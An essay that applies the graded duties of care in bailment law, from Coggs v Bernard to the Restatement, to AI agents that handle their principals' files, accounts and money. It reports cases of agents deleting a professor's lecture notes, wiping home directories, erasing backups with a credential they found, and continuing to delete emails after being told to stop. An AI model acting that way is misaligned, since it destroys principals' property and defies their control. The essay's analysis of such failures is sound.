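# Graded duties of care for AI agents handling a principal's belongings

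## What does an AI agent hold for its principal, and how can it do damage?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rather than only answering questions. People give agents access to their documents, accounts and money, and the agents sometimes destroy what they hold. People and businesses that hold others' goods, from cloakroom attendants to warehouse companies, have posed the same problem for centuries, and lawyers deal with it under the law of bailment. The level of care that classical bailment law requires depends on who benefits from the arrangement. AI researchers have approached the problem by penalizing agents during training for changing things unrelated to their task.

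### A deleted syllabus

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), a report in the Polish magazine PC Format, reproduces his post saying that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and "a year of con law lecture notes" during his lunch break.

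The fullest account, Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), relays the message that Baude found on his return. Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not corrected it, but it had deleted the final syllabus for the autumn 2026 term and the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Claude reported this before Baude had noticed anything, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or whether it should try. PC Format translates the message as saying that the files could not be recovered, while Sina's translation says that they had not yet been recovered, which is more consistent with the question about Dropbox.

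Baude got everything back, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reported. Dropbox, which stores copies of a user's files online, keeps earlier versions, and Claude's mistake did not affect those. It is unclear why Claude deleted the files. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the public does not know which Claude model Baude used or how it accessed his files. Claude may have misread the instruction, its file-handling tools may have had a bug, or its permissions may have been wider than anyone intended.

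### What people hand over

Files are the oldest and simplest example of what an agent holds for its principal. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers, can read files, change documents and run system commands to the extent its user authorises. Programmers also give agents code and databases, often with the passwords that protect them.

Personal agents have access to more of a household's affairs. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month; they had previously required a $100 plan. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, adds that each Dot has its own cloud computer and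 keeps working between conversations. With permission it can fill in saved website logins, and in the United States it can check out with a payment wallet, though the user still approves every purchase. In examples from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user agrees, or helps rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event.

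AI agents can handle physical goods through robots, though there are still few examples. 1X's home robot, NEO, has hands with touch sensing and force control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores, and names glassware as at risk. Start-ups have begun to test humanoid robots for home use, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years. A broken glass can't be restored from an earlier version, as a document often can, so the question of care will be harder to put off for physical goods than for documents.

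### How the damage happens

An agent can do damage by acting on the wrong object. In August 2026, Claude mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files, for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In another case, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a collision between variables, the named values in a program. A safety system had switched the work to an older model shortly before, and the switch may have contributed.

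Cross relays a case from September 2026 that nobody has independently verified. A developer told a coding agent to modify only a test copy of some files and not to touch the originals. The agent deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. The folders contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, so the originals appeared to be inside the copy. The agent also wiped the local Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to restore lost work.

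Too much access makes such mistakes worse. Cross mentions a report that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude, deleted the live data and backups of a product named PocketOS. The agent had been troubleshooting a test environment when it found a credential for the company's infrastructure. Unlike Baude's backup, which survived because Claude couldn't reach it, these backups were accessible to the agent.

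An agent can do damage with its principal's money by spending it in ways the principal did not want. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, as a case of an agent going beyond its user's wishes.

### Principals, providers and side effects

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose belongings it handles. Baude was Claude's principal when he asked it to update his notes. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and offers it to the principal. Baude's provider was Anthropic, and a Dots user's provider is OpenAI.

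The term "principal" comes from agency law, where an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Claude made no such agreement, and Riedl and Desai warn against treating a software agent as equivalent to a human one. In computer science, an "agent" is only a system that pursues an objective by changing its environment.

A side effect is a change an agent makes that its task did not call for. The deletion of Baude's syllabus was a side effect. Correcting the page number would not have been one, and Claude's failure to correct the number it found was an unfinished task, not a side effect. A task can also call for changes that the instruction does not mention. For example, to renumber pages safely, an agent might make a temporary copy of a document and delete the copy afterwards. That deletion would not be a side effect,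 even though Baude's instruction did not mention temporary copies.

### Why an instruction never lists everything

Baude's request was a few words long and contained no warning about the syllabus, because a person who asks for new page numbers does not think of the syllabus. A longer request could not have covered every risk either. It would have had to name every file on the computer and everything that could go wrong with each one, including renaming, moving, overwriting or emailing it to a stranger. Riedl and Desai make the general point that once an AI system and its surroundings are complicated enough, nobody can realistically write down everything it may do or everything it must avoid.

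Agency law addressed this difficulty long before computers through implied authority, which allows a human agent to do what he or she reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 the next morning for no more than $100, and does not name a carrier. The agent finds one service at $95 and another at $75, but doubts that the cheaper one is reliable. The agent probably has the authority to choose the $95 service. If the agent spends $150 and the extra spending counts as unauthorised, the agent owes the principal the $50 difference.

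This rule depends mostly on what the agent "reasonably understands", which varies with circumstances, so no fixed list can settle it in advance. An agent buying groceries has implied authority to look for the best price, but during an outbreak of bird flu the best available price for eggs might be very high, and the agent must weigh paying it against going without.

An agent can also cause a loss when the instruction states the relevant constraint. The developer with the 48,000 files had written that constraint down, but the agent was wrong about which folder was the copy. A longer instruction would not have prevented this mistake. Care therefore has to include checking what an object is before destroying it, as well as guessing what the principal would want.

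### Reward and penalty

AI companies shape such habits mainly through training. In the relevant stage, as Riedl and Desai describe it, a program scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score is called the reward, and a penalty is an amount subtracted from it. For example, a trainer might add one point for each page reference that an agent updates correctly and subtract one for each unrelated file it deletes. These penalties only change a score. Software can't face the financial or criminal penalties that human agents can face for misbehaving.

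The size of a penalty matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a set of notes contains 40 outdated references. A careful agent checks each file before changing it, runs out of time and fixes 36. A hasty agent fixes all 40 but also deletes 30 unrelated files. If each fix earns one point and deletions carry no penalty, the hasty agent scores 40 and the careful one 36, so training favours haste. A penalty of a tenth of a point per deleted file lowers the hasty agent's score to 37, which is still higher than the careful agent's. A penalty of one point per file lowers it to 10, which is well below.

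Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large one is not automatically safe, because an agent can avoid it by never touching anything. Researchers' formulas are more elaborate than a count of deleted files, but they also include a penalty size that somebody has to choose.

### The coat check and the question of care

A theatregoer who leaves a coat at a cloakroom still owns it. The cloakroom has possession of the coat for the evening, for a limited purpose, and must give it back when the owner returns with the ticket. This is a bailment, the legal relation in which one person holds goods that belong to another and must return them or deal with them as directed. The theatregoer is the bailor, and the business that runs the cloakroom is the bailee.

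Bailment depends on possession. If a theatre only provides hooks by the door, nobody takes charge of the coat, so there is normally no bailment. A sale or gift is not a bailment either, because ownership passes. Bailment law developed around things a person can physically hold, so it fits a robot holding a wine glass more easily than a chatbot holding a password. Its ideas about looking after other people's property may still be useful for both.

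Under classical bailment law, how much care a person owes to someone else's belongings depends on who benefits. A person who borrows a neighbour's horse, for example, is held to a higher standard than one who looks after a neighbour's trunk as a favour. Applying this rule directly to AI agents gives odd results. A Dot comes with a $20 subscription, while its rival, Meta's Muse, is free in the markets where it is available, as Keverenge notes. If payment decided the standard of care, Muse would owe less care than a Dot to the same inbox.

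The price is also a poor guide to who gains, because a provider may earn money from sellers as well as from users. News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, an archived news report from 2025, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of a possible 2% fee on sales made through the company's "deep research" software. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys an item for $450 when another seller offers it for $425, because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. An agent that is free to use can therefore still be a commercial venture, and it is hard to describe a bailee who stands to profit as doing a favour.

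### Three meanings of "duty of care"

In law, a duty of care binds a person or a company. A cloakroom business that carelessly loses a coat has to compensate the owner, which gives it a reason to watch the coats. An AI agent cannot owe a duty in this sense, because it has no money of its own and no court can order it to pay. Someone who wants compensation for a deleted syllabus has to seek it from a person or company behind the agent.

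Engineers can also mean a rule that a model learns in training. OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told Sherwood News that the company had trained its ChatGPT agent, a forerunner of Dots, to ask users for permission before tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. News Sniffer's report adds that the model had learned to confirm with the user before any destructive or irreversible action. The great advantage of such a rule is that it can cover situations nobody listed. But it is only a tendency, and it depends on how well the model understands the situation. A habit of asking before deleting anything valuable does not help if the agent mistakes a home directory for a temporary backup.

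The phrase can also refer to a limit in the software around the model. When OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts in May 2026, it made the access read-only, so ChatGPT could analyse balances and transactions but not move money (Quartz, 2026). Such a limit holds no matter how badly the model misjudges, so Cross advises users to grant an agent write access only to the files its task requires. With that arrangement, Claude could not have deleted Baude's syllabus, although it could still have ruined the old notes. However, such limits also block useful actions, since an agent that cannot move money cannot pay the electricity bill.

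A trained rule and a software limit can look identical to the user. For example, a Dot asks for approval before it buys something. If the wallet blocks payments without that approval, the protection is a software limit and works even when the model is confused. But if the model has only learned to ask, it can spend the money without approval after a single lapse.

Using bailment's scale of care to set a training penalty for side effects applies a legal idea to model training, where the conditions are different. A judge looks at one loss after it has happened and can ask what the holder knew and what the parties had agreed. A trainer has to fix a formula beforehand for a great many tasks, and the formula can account for who benefits only if somebody has found a way to express that as a number.

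## Why does bailment law ask more care of some holders than of others?

In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), English judges began to grade the care that a bailee owes. William Bernard agreed to move several barrels of John Coggs's brandy from Brooks Market in Holborn, London, to a cellar in Water Street, about half a mile away. During the unloading a barrel broke, and Coggs lost 150 gallons. In another report, *Coggs v Bernard ER 234*, Bernard moved a single cask from one cellar to another. In both reports, he worked for free and handled the brandy carelessly.

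Coggs sued, and a jury found for him. Bernard's side then asked the judges to throw out the verdict, because Coggs had not described Bernard as a professional porter or said that he would be paid. English courts generally refused to enforce a promise unless the person who made it got something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Bernard's side argued that if he got nothing, he owed Coggs no duty.

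The four judges of the King's Bench disagreed with Bernard. Chief Justice John Holt accepted that Bernard could have changed his mind and left the brandy where it was, but held that once he picked it up, he had to handle it properly. Holt said Coggs's trust in Bernard was "a sufficient consideration to oblige him to careful management". Justice Gould also based the claim on that trust and Bernard's acceptance of it.

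A favour can therefore create a duty of care. Holt also thought that the lack of pay limited the duty. He said that Bernard would not have been liable if a drunken passer-by had pierced the cask, because Bernard was not being paid.

### The strict rule before 1703

Until then the leading decision had been the much harsher Southcote's Case (1601). Southcote left goods with a man named Bennet, a thief took them, and the court made Bennet pay, although nobody had shown that he was careless. Anyone who accepted goods for safekeeping was liable for their loss, even if he took them as a favour, unless he had said otherwise at the start. Edward Coke, who reported the case, advised readers to accept goods only on the terms that they would look after them as they did their own.

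Oliver Wendell Holmes traced this rule to cattle theft in *The Bailee at Common Law*, a lecture published in 1881. In early Germanic and English law, only the person keeping the cattle could pursue a thief. An owner who had left a cow with a neighbour had no claim against the thief, so the neighbour had to recover the cow or pay for it. Owners later gained the right to sue thieves themselves, which removed the reason for the rule, but courts went on applying it for centuries.

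By the late 17th century some judges were uncomfortable with the strict rule in Southcote's Case. In 1681 Chief Justice Pemberton heard a case in which robbers had taken goods from a man who was keeping them purely as a favour, and he refused to make the man pay. Holmes also points out that the old cases concerned theft and other wrongful taking, where the holder could at least in theory sue the thief. Coggs's brandy had been spilt, so Holt did not need to reject Southcote's Case to decide who should pay for it. He rejected it anyway, in a survey of the whole subject that influenced later law far more than his decision about the brandy. He kept the strict rule for common carriers, who transport goods for the public for pay.

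### From six kinds of bailment to three tiers

Holt divided bailments into six kinds. An owner might leave goods with someone for free safekeeping, lend them for free, hire them out, or pawn them. The owner might also give them to someone to carry or work on, for pay or, as with the brandy, for free. Holt took much of this from Roman law, which he knew through Bracton, a medieval English writer.

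Holt gave the different kinds of bailment different duties, but the duties did not yet form a neat scale. The unpaid keeper was liable only for gross neglect. The borrower was "bound to the strictest care and diligence" (as quoted by the legal research service Alexi) and liable for "the least neglect", because he used the goods for free. But Holt also required the utmost care from someone who paid to hire goods, although a hire benefits both sides.

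William Jones organized these rules in *An Essay on the Law of Bailments* (1781) by making the standard of care depend on who benefits, which lowered the hirer's duty to ordinary care. Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, developed the scheme for American lawyers in his *Commentaries on the Law of Bailments* (1832). According to Rubin's *Bailment and Deposit in Louisiana* (1975), Story fitted the Roman categories into the modern arrangement of three standards. The definitions of care in the table below come from *A Treatise on the Law of Contracts* by his son, William W. Story.

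| Who benefits | Examples | Care owed | Fault that makes the holder liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner | Free safekeeping, free carriage | Slight: what careless and inattentive people give their own affairs | Gross negligence |
| Both | Hire, pawn, paid storage or repair | Ordinary: what people of average prudence give their own affairs | Ordinary negligence |
| Only the holder | Free loan | Great: what very prudent people give their own affairs | Slight negligence |

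The last two columns run in opposite directions because a person who owes only slight care has to behave very badly to be liable, while a borrower, who owes great care, is liable for a small lapse. In *Altman v. Aronson* (1919), the highest court of Massachusetts dealt with buyers who had sent back silk because it did not match the sample, which made them unpaid holders of the seller's goods. LexPlug's summary of *Altman v. Aronson* defines gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an utter indifference to one's legal duty.

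Each of the three tiers uses the habits of a certain kind of person as its standard of care, and what that person would do depends on the goods and the circumstances. In 1822 Joseph Story told a jury that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time would be no more than ordinary neglect, but that doing the same with a bag of jewels or gold would be gross negligence. William Story adds that trade customs matter too. If coal merchants usually leave coal on an open wharf overnight, a wharf owner who does the same may not be liable when somebody steals it.

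The cases behind the scheme also don't fit it neatly. Unpaid carriage is in the lowest tier, yet in 1703 the judges upheld a verdict against Bernard for plain carelessness, without requiring Coggs to show that it was gross. Roman law had a similar exception. Someone who kept goods for free under a deposit was liable only for gross fault or bad faith, but someone who performed an unpaid service under the contract called mandate could owe full care, at least by the time of Justinian in the 6th century. The Romans evidently distinguished storing a friend's chest from undertaking to do something with it.

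### The four keepers of Jewish law

Jewish law grades holders in a similar order, but what each one owes depends mainly on how the loss happened. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, names four kinds of keeper in the tractate Bava Metzia (7:8): the unpaid keeper, the paid keeper, the renter and the borrower.

| Keeper | Negligence | Theft or loss | Unavoidable accident |
|---|---|---|---|
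| Unpaid keeper | Pays | Swears an oath and does not pay | Swears an oath and does not pay |
| Paid keeper | Pays | Pays | Swears an oath and does not pay |
| Renter | Pays | Pays | Swears an oath and does not pay |
| Borrower | Pays | Pays | Pays |

In the Mishnah, the unpaid keeper swears an oath in every case, and the borrower pays in every case. The paid keeper and the renter swear if an animal has broken a limb, died or been captured, and pay if it is lost or stolen. Negligence is not listed separately, but an unpaid keeper has to swear that he was not negligent, so a negligent one cannot take the oath and must pay.

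These rules rest on three passages in Exodus 22. In the first, a man keeping money or goods for someone else owes nothing if a thief steals them from his house, once he has cleared himself of taking them. In the second, a man keeping a neighbour's ox, sheep or donkey must pay if a thief takes it. If it dies or is injured and nobody saw it happen, he owes nothing, provided he swears that he is innocent. In the third, a borrower must pay for an animal that is hurt or dies, unless its owner was with it at the time.

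Neither of the first two passages in Exodus mentions paying the keeper. The rabbis of the Talmud assigned the first to unpaid keepers and the second to paid ones. The 12th-century commentator Rashbam, reading the plain text, took the first to be about goods, which people keep indoors with their own, and the second to be about animals, which graze outside and need guarding against thieves. On his reading, the keeper's duty depends on what the job involves.

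The Mishnah's rules and the three classical tiers lead to different results when a holder has been careful. Suppose a thief breaks into a well-run stable and takes a horse. Under the classical tiers, the stable owner owes nothing because he used ordinary care. Under the Mishnah's rule, a paid keeper has to pay, though later authorities excuse him for armed robbery, which he could not have prevented. If lightning kills a borrowed horse, the borrower owes nothing under the classical tiers, because he was not even slightly careless, but under Jewish law he has to replace it. He is excused if the owner was with the animal at the time, as Exodus provides, or if it died from the work he borrowed it for, as when an ox collapses during normal ploughing.

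A court using this method has less need to judge how careful the holder was. It has to find out what happened, and the oath helps where there were no witnesses. However, some careful holders have to pay.

### Why the benefit might matter

The first argument for grading is that it is unfair to ask much of a volunteer. Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of Roman law from 533, says that an owner who leaves his goods with a careless friend should partly blame his own readiness to trust. The owner chose the friend, probably knew his habits, and could have paid a professional. There is also a practical worry that people will stop doing favours if they might have to pay for somebody else's furniture.

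Payment supports a higher standard of care because it can cover precautions. A warehouse company can spend part of its fees on locks and night watchmen, and an owner who pays for storage reasonably expects this. But payment is a crude measure of how much care to require. A cloakroom might charge a dollar to hold a thousand-dollar coat, and a friend who holds it for free might have a better lock.

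Holt was strict with borrowers because they have the benefit of the goods. The owner of a lent horse goes without it for a month and earns nothing, while the borrower uses it for free. It seems right that the risk should go with the benefit. But this argument supports more than a duty of great care. If the borrower should bear the risk because he has all the benefit, it is hard to see why the owner should bear the loss when lightning kills the horse. The Jewish rule applies the argument fully by making the borrower bear that loss too.

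These are mostly arguments about fairness between two people. Economists and many judges instead assess carelessness by asking whether a precaution was worth the burden of taking it.

### A formula with no place for the benefit

The American judge Learned Hand gave this idea its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was away, and it sank. To decide whether his absence was careless, Hand compared three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the loss (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

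B < P × L.

When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P has to be the amount by which the probability falls.

Suppose an owner goes abroad for a year and leaves a painting worth $5,000 with a friend. There is a 3% chance that someone will steal it during the year, and a $40 lock would reduce the chance to 1%. The lock lowers the probability by two percentage points, so P × L is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100. The lock costs less than that, so the friend is negligent if he doesn't fit it.

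Hand's formula requires the same care from a storage company, or from a borrower who wanted the painting for his dining room, if the cost of the lock, the chance of theft and the value of the painting are the same. The formula has no term for who benefits from the bailment.

Suppose a court regards the missing lock as ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. Under the classical tiers, the company and the borrower would be liable for a theft but the friend would not, so the friend has no legal reason to buy the lock. Without the lock, the expected loss is $150 a year (3% of $5,000). With it, the total cost is $90 ($40 for the lock plus a remaining expected loss of $50, which is 1% of $5,000), so the lenient rule wastes $60.

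That calculation assumes that the friend will take the painting under either rule. He might refuse if a mistake could cost him $5,000. The owner would then need a storage company, which charges, say, $150 a year and leaves a 1% risk of theft. The fee and the expected loss total $200, compared with $150 for the careless friend. The case for leniency therefore depends partly on how many volunteers a stricter duty would put off, which the formula doesn't include. The owner could also avoid the problem by paying for the lock.

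The highest tier requires more care than Hand's formula does. In a house where a lock can't be fitted, an alarm that does the same job might cost $130. That is more than the $100 it saves, so leaving it out is not negligent on Hand's test. A very prudent person might buy it anyway, and a borrower who owes great care might therefore be liable for not doing so. Efficiency does not justify making him buy the alarm, but it might justify making him bear the risk, so that he borrows the painting only if having it is worth more to him than the expected loss.

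The formula can indirectly capture some of the intuition behind the tiers. A storage company with a guard already on duty can watch one more painting for almost nothing, so its burden of precaution (B) is low. A borrowed horse is more likely to get hurt on the road than in its owner's field, so the probability of harm (P) is high. On this view, who benefits is a rough stand-in for facts that a court could examine directly, and it will sometimes suggest the wrong level of care.

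### The attack on degrees of negligence

Nineteenth-century judges complained, more basically, that nobody could tell the degrees of negligence apart. In *Wilson v Brett* (1843), a defendant experienced with horses rode another man's horse without pay to show it to a possible buyer, and it fell on slippery ground. Baron Rolfe, one of the judges, said he could see no difference between negligence and gross negligence except an abusive adjective. The court held the rider liable because a person skilled with horses must use that skill even when he rides for free. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unpaid holder need only take as much care as a careless person would.

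Justice Benjamin Curtis of the US Supreme Court went further in *Steamboat New World v. King*, decided in the 1850s. The case concerned a man travelling free of charge on a steamboat when its boiler exploded, and did not involve bailment. Curtis wrote that the meaning of slight, ordinary and gross negligence "is not fixed, or capable of being so", because the terms overlap and what they require changes with the circumstances. He argued that the jury ultimately decides in each case what the duty was and whether the defendant failed in it, so the courts might as well give up on definitions that do not help the jury.

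William Story used examples to defend the distinction between degrees of carelessness. A money-changer who leaves his shop unlocked during a short daytime errand is careless, but one who leaves it open all night with the money on the counter is clearly more careless. Likewise, a hotel guest looking after somebody's jewels is more careless if he leaves them overnight on a table in the public sitting room than if he leaves them in an unlocked trunk in his room. Story also noted that the law distinguishes murder from manslaughter although some killings are hard to classify. His examples show that the extremes differ, but they help less with the cases in between, which are the ones people are likely to take to court.

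Several English judges wanted to keep the word "gross" even though they could not define it. Justice Crompton agreed with the remark that two things can differ even if nobody can draw a strict line between them. In *Giblin v McMullen*, decided in the late 1860s, a bank was keeping a customer's securities for free when its own cashier stole them. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, did not make the bank pay. Lord Chelmsford conceded that "gross negligence" does not work as a definition, but he thought it was a useful label because some bailees are liable for less than others.

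Justice Montague Smith suggested a better wording, defining degrees of care instead of degrees of negligence. Negligence would then always mean failing to take the care that was due, and the amount due could vary. This answers Baron Rolfe's complaint about the adjective, but a jury still has to decide how much less care an unpaid holder owes.

It can be hard to tell which tier applies, even when the tiers are clearly defined. *Liability of the Parties to a Bailment*, a chapter from a law textbook, gives the example of a bank that offers a customer a free safe-deposit box. The lack of a charge suggests that the bank is doing a favour and owes only slight care, but the bank offers the box because it wants the customer's account, which suggests that both sides benefit and the bank owes ordinary care. A free AI agent whose provider earns commission from sellers is hard to classify for the same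 reason.

One American court dealt with a bank that had accepted a box for safekeeping merely because its owner had an account there. The court applied the lowest tier of care, which made the bank liable only for gross negligence. But it counted as gross negligence the omission of any care that business people would think indispensable to the box's security, which made the lowest tier look much like the middle one.

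A legislature can avoid these problems by setting a single standard. Section 151 of the Indian Contract Act (1872) requires every bailee, paid or unpaid, to take as much care of the goods as a person of ordinary prudence would, in similar circumstances, take of his own goods of the same bulk, quality and value. India thus did not adopt the tiers that Jones had worked out before he went to Calcutta. A 1950 ordinance in the Malay States used the same single standard as India.

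England's Court of Appeal moved the same way in *Houghland v R R Low (Luxury Coaches) Ltd* (1962). A passenger's suitcase disappeared after a coach broke down and the luggage was moved to another. The lawyers argued about whether the company had carried the suitcase for pay or as a gratuitous bailee. Lord Justice Ormerod thought this was the wrong question. He had always had trouble understanding what gross negligence was, and he said the standard of care is whatever the circumstances of the particular case demand.

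A uniform standard still requires judgement. "Similar circumstances" can include the value of the goods, the holder's skill and perhaps even whether he was helping a friend. Both this standard and the tiers require more care for jewels than for apples. But the tiers set the level of care by who benefits, while the uniform standard treats that as at most one fact among many. The uniform standard seems better suited to cases like the safe-deposit box, where it is unclear who benefits. Its drawback is that a volunteer is less able to predict how far the law will protect him.

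### Where the tiers survive

*Liability of the Parties to a Bailment* says that most courts in the United States still use the three tiers, a scheme it calls "complex (some say annoying)", while others require ordinary care under the circumstances. Rubin found in 1975 that courts and textbook writers had trouble telling the standards apart but kept using them.

The US Supreme Court applied the lowest tier, slight care, in *Preston v. Prather* (1891), holding that an unpaid bailee is responsible for a loss only if he was grossly negligent. The bailees were Chicago bankers whose assistant cashier stole bonds they were keeping for a customer. The bankers had learned that he was speculating, which his salary could hardly cover, and had left him with access to the bonds. The court held them liable, expecting a good deal of a bank even under this standard. It thought that people who leave valuables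 with a bank may expect protection against thieves inside it as well as burglars outside, even when they pay nothing.

South Carolina also keeps the tiers, with some confusion. In *McLaughlin v. Sears Roebuck & Co.*, a customer bought new tyres, left the old ones at the shop, and found months later that they were no longer available. SC Lawyer's *What's So Different About Bailment?* (2020) explains that the sale might suggest a benefit to both sides, but the state's supreme court treated storing the old tyres as a favour to the customer, so the shop would be liable only for gross negligence. The court described gross negligence as a failure to use ordinary care. If that description is right, being in the lowest tier did not reduce the care the shop owed.

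Colorado has merged the lower two tiers of care and may still apply the highest. Under the model jury instructions in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Bailors and Bailees*, a bailee must take reasonable care of the owner's property. The notes apply this to unpaid holders too, citing *Christensen v. Hoover* (1982), which made them liable for simple negligence. But when only the holder benefits, according to the notes, the law may require more care and judges have to change the instruction. A Colorado resident who stores a neighbour's bicycle for free therefore owes the same care as a paid storage company, and one who borrows the bicycle may owe more.

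The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, has made the most recent attempt to organise American bailment law. Its Restatements summarise state law, and courts often follow them although they are not binding. The institute's *Bailments and the Restatement Fourth of Property* (2021) introduces the first property Restatement to attempt to treat bailment as a single doctrine. On May 18, 2022, the institute's members voted to adopt the bailments chapter, according to Scalia Law School's *Professor Newman’s Restatement Draft Adopted by American Law Institute* (2022).

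Several years before that vote, Henry Smith, the Harvard professor who leads the project, wrote in *Smith on Newman on Bailments* (2016) that a bailee is normally liable for damage or theft only if the bailee failed to take reasonable care. He drew no distinction there between paid and unpaid holders. (Care is no defence to delivering the goods to the wrong person.) The tentative outline in The ALI Adviser's *Property* has one section on categories of bailment and another on "Standards of Care Applicable to Bailees". The plural allows for more than one standard, so reasonable care may be the normal rule in the Restatement without being the only one. Two further sections cover contracts that alter the standard and the limits on such contracts.

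## Which bailment rules apply whoever benefits?

The tiers of care apply only to what a holder does within the owner's terms. A borrower who takes excellent care of a horse may still have to pay for it if he rides it somewhere the owner did not allow. Courts are stricter with a holder who goes outside those terms or gives the goods to the wrong person, and strictest with common carriers. They also expect any holder, paid or unpaid, to explain a loss.

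### Riding north

In *Coggs v Bernard*, Chief Justice Holt gave the example of a horse lent for a journey west, or for a month. In the passage that Alexi reproduces, a borrower who rides north instead is liable for any accident on that journey, and one who keeps the horse for longer than a month is liable for any accident after the month ends. Holt reasoned that the borrower has used the horse "contrary to the trust he was lent to him under", and that the accident might not have happened if the borrower had kept to the terms.

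The horse could also have stumbled on the road west, but Holt did not require the owner to prove that the northern road was more dangerous. Some later judges wanted a closer link between the unauthorized use and the loss. In one American case, a man pasturing somebody else's horse rode it fifteen miles without permission. The horse died within a few hours, though not because of the ride, and the court did not make him pay.

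Holt was discussing a borrower, who owes great care anyway, but the rule also covers people in the lowest tier. Page writes in *The Law Of Contracts* that a holder who acts only for the owner's benefit is liable for breaking the owner's instructions even if he uses due care afterwards. A neighbour who agrees to keep a trunk in his attic but moves it to his garage can't defend himself by saying that he was doing a favour and the garage was dry.

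Christopher Newman, the law professor who drafted the Restatement's chapter on bailments, explains this strictness in *Bailment and the Property/Contract Interface* (2015) through the idea of a licence, meaning permission to do something that would otherwise be a wrong. As Smith summarises the argument, the bailee has a licence to do certain things with the goods, and going beyond it violates the owner's property rights, just as a stranger would violate them by taking the goods. On Newman's account, a borrower who rides a horse north in breach of the terms therefore has no defence in having ridden it gently, just as a stranger who took it without asking would have none.

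This account does not depend on payment, or even on a contract. Someone who finds a lost watch is a bailee even if he has never spoken to its owner. The account therefore suits an AI agent that its principal uses for free, since the principal still decides what the agent may touch.

For an agent, the equivalent of Holt's journey west is the scope of its permission, meaning which folders, accounts and sums of money it may use, for what purpose and until when. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after a successful trial on a test account. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and carried on after she told it to stop. From then on it was like a borrower who keeps the horse after the month is over, and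 having sorted the emails carefully would be no defence.

The parallel is weaker when the terms are unclear. "West" is a clear instruction, but principals leave most of their terms unsaid. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, wiped about 240 gigabytes from the Downloads folder and other places after being asked to move some source code to another drive. A court would easily read a ban on deleting the downloads into that request, but would find it harder to decide whether an agent that needs disk space may delete an old installer.

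Access settings also don't determine what an agent is entitled to do. An agent that runs under its user's account can usually delete whatever the user can, and the agent in the PocketOS loss had found a working credential. Similarly, a parking valet has the car keys but isn't entitled to use the car for a personal trip.

An agent can also go beyond its terms accidentally, because of a single character, whereas a rider generally knows when he has turned north. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a command that Claude wrote during routine maintenance to delete three project folders. The command ended with the symbol for the user's home directory, so it deleted that too. The developer lost years of work and family photos, as well as the computer's stored passwords, without which Claude Code itself stopped working.

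Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, accepts that digital files can be objects of property, but argues that cloud storage isn't really like bailment because people can use a file without having exclusive control of it. Someone who shares a document still has it, unlike someone who lends a horse. This objection is weaker when an agent deletes the only copy, because the owner then loses the file completely.

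### The wrong customer

A dry cleaner who hands a suit to the wrong customer, which lawyers call misdelivery, is liable to its owner even if he was careful. He would normally be liable for a theft only if he had failed to take reasonable care. Smith finds this difference a little troubling. He sees why courts are strict with a bailee who deliberately breaks the terms, but a dry cleaner who mixes up two tickets has made an honest mistake. Newman can answer that the dry cleaner's licence never included giving the suit to a stranger. That explains why the mistake counts as a wrong, but it is less clear why the law should treat it more strictly than leaving a window open for a thief.

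Merrill and Smith (2001), in *The Property/Contract Interface*, explain that strict liability for misdelivery puts the risk on the bailee because it has better information than the owner. Misdelivery benefits whoever receives the goods, so a dishonest bailee could hand them to a friend "by mistake", and the owner would struggle to prove that it was deliberate. Even an honest bailee knows far better than its customers what checks it makes at the counter. The size of the loss cannot explain the rule, since the owner of a suit is left without it whether it is lost or misdelivered, and has some chance of recovering a misdelivered one from the other customer.

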